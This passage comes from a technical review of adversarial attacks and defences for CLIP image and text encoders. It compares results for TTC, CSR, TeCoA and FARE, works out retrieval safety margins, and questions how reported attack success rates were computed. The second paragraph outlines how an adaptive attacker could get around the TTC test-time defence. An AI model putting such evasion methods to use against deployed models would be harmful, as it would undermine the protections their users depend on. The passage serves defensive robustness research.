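The same paper's results for fine-tuned encoders look odd for a similar reason. TeCoA scores 42.3% under attack and 43.6% without, and on aircraft it too scores higher under attack, probably because the noise was made with ordinary CLIP's gradients rather than TeCoA's own. Xing and colleagues, whose attacker has the deployed encoder's weights, measured scores of 26.54% for a TeCoA encoder at 1/255 and 6.51% at 4/255. The comparison between CSR and fine-tuning in the paper by Nie and colleagues therefore probably doesn't favour either side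 in the way it seems to, because both faced noise made for a different target.

An attacker who knows about TTC can adapt to it in at least two ways. They can run the counterattack inside every step of their own search and compute the gradient of the final answer, averaging over several random starts. They can also look for a perturbation that leaves the embedding sensitive enough to pass the 20% test, so that TTC adds only random noise. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have got around test-time defences for ordinary classifiers in this way, and they discuss possible attacks on TTC. At 4/255 attackers hardly need this knowledge, since AutoAttack defeats TTC almost completely without it.

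CSR should be harder to evade. To pass its first check, the noise has to survive blurring, which forces it into coarse patterns that need about eight times the budget. Nie and colleagues also found that the gradient for fooling CLIP and the gradient for keeping the noise coarse point in partly opposite directions. However, these findings don't measure how well CSR holds up when an attacker optimises against it.

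CSR gives little protection against attacks outside the pixel budget when its assumption fails. It keeps 57.3% accuracy on ImageNet pictures with an adversarial patch in the corner, but only 3.7% against a change to the colour curves, which blurring cannot remove. Undefended CLIP keeps 2.2% against the same colour change.

### Does a hardened image encoder protect retrieval?

In theory, FARE should give some protection. Suppose training keeps every attacked embedding within a distance $d$ of the clean one, with all embeddings scaled to length 1. In text retrieval, an attack can then reduce the correct caption's lead over a wrong one by at most $d\|r-w\|$. In the earlier example, $\|r-w\|$ is 0.77, so a lead of 0.03 is safe if $d$ is below 0.039.

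In image retrieval, an attack can lower an image's score by up to $d$, and can also raise a competing image's score by up to $d$ if the attacker controls both images. A lead of 0.03 is then safe only if $d$ is below 0.015. Fine-tuning doesn't guarantee any particular $d$, and large collections contain many captions and images with small leads.

Hardened models can keep most of their clean recall. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, hardening both encoders of ViT-L/14 lowered image-retrieval R@1 on MSCOCO from 49.11% to 48.71%. The loss was 1.8 points for ViT-H/14 and 4.7 for ViT-g/14.

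However, its retrieval attack changes only the search query. Altering two characters reduced R@1 on the hardened ViT-L/14 to 40.22%, an ASR of at least 17%, compared with 38% for the ordinary model. This result supports the hardened text encoder but doesn't measure how image noise would affect the same search.

Ren and colleagues included noise when they tested transfer attacks on fine-tuned models. Taken at face value, their results suggest that hardening the image encoder made CLIP easier to attack. SGA's joint attack, computed on ALBEF, scored 58.00% for text retrieval on TeCoA and 41.60% on FARE, against 32.39% on ordinary CLIP-ViT.

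The changed words are a more likely cause than the pixels. TeCoA and FARE leave the text encoder unchanged, so altering a caption shifts its embedding exactly as far as before. On ordinary CLIP-ViT, SGA's word changes alone defeated 27.24% of text searches when transferred from ALBEF, while its image noise alone defeated 10.92%. If fine-tuning also narrows the correct caption's lead, the same word change does more damage. For example, a change that lowers the caption's score by 0.02 can erase a lead of 0.015 but not one of 0.03. The classification results from Nie and colleagues also support this explanation, since noise that probably came from ordinary CLIP lowered TeCoA's accuracy by only about one point.

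The comparison may also mix different encoders. "CLIP-ViT" in these studies means ViT-B/16, but the fine-tuned models in the classification tests above include FARE versions of ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14. Unless the fine-tuned models in the retrieval test are also ViT-B/16, part of the gap could come from the difference in encoders.

The three success rates may also have different denominators. The 32.39% for CLIP-ViT is 264 of its 815 initial hits, but 58.00% and 41.60% are both exact multiples of 0.1%, as they would be if the testers had divided by all 1,000 queries. This is only a hint, because two such figures would arise by chance about one time in a hundred.

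If those two figures are failure rates over all queries, they include the queries that the fine-tuned models got wrong before the attack. Recall under attack would be 42.0% for TeCoA and 58.4% for FARE. Ordinary CLIP-ViT, which kept 551 of its 815 hits, would have at least 55.1%. FARE would do about as well as the ordinary model under this attack, or slightly better, and TeCoA's poor result could come largely from low clean recall. An image-only run with the original captions, reported with each model's clean recall, would settle this.
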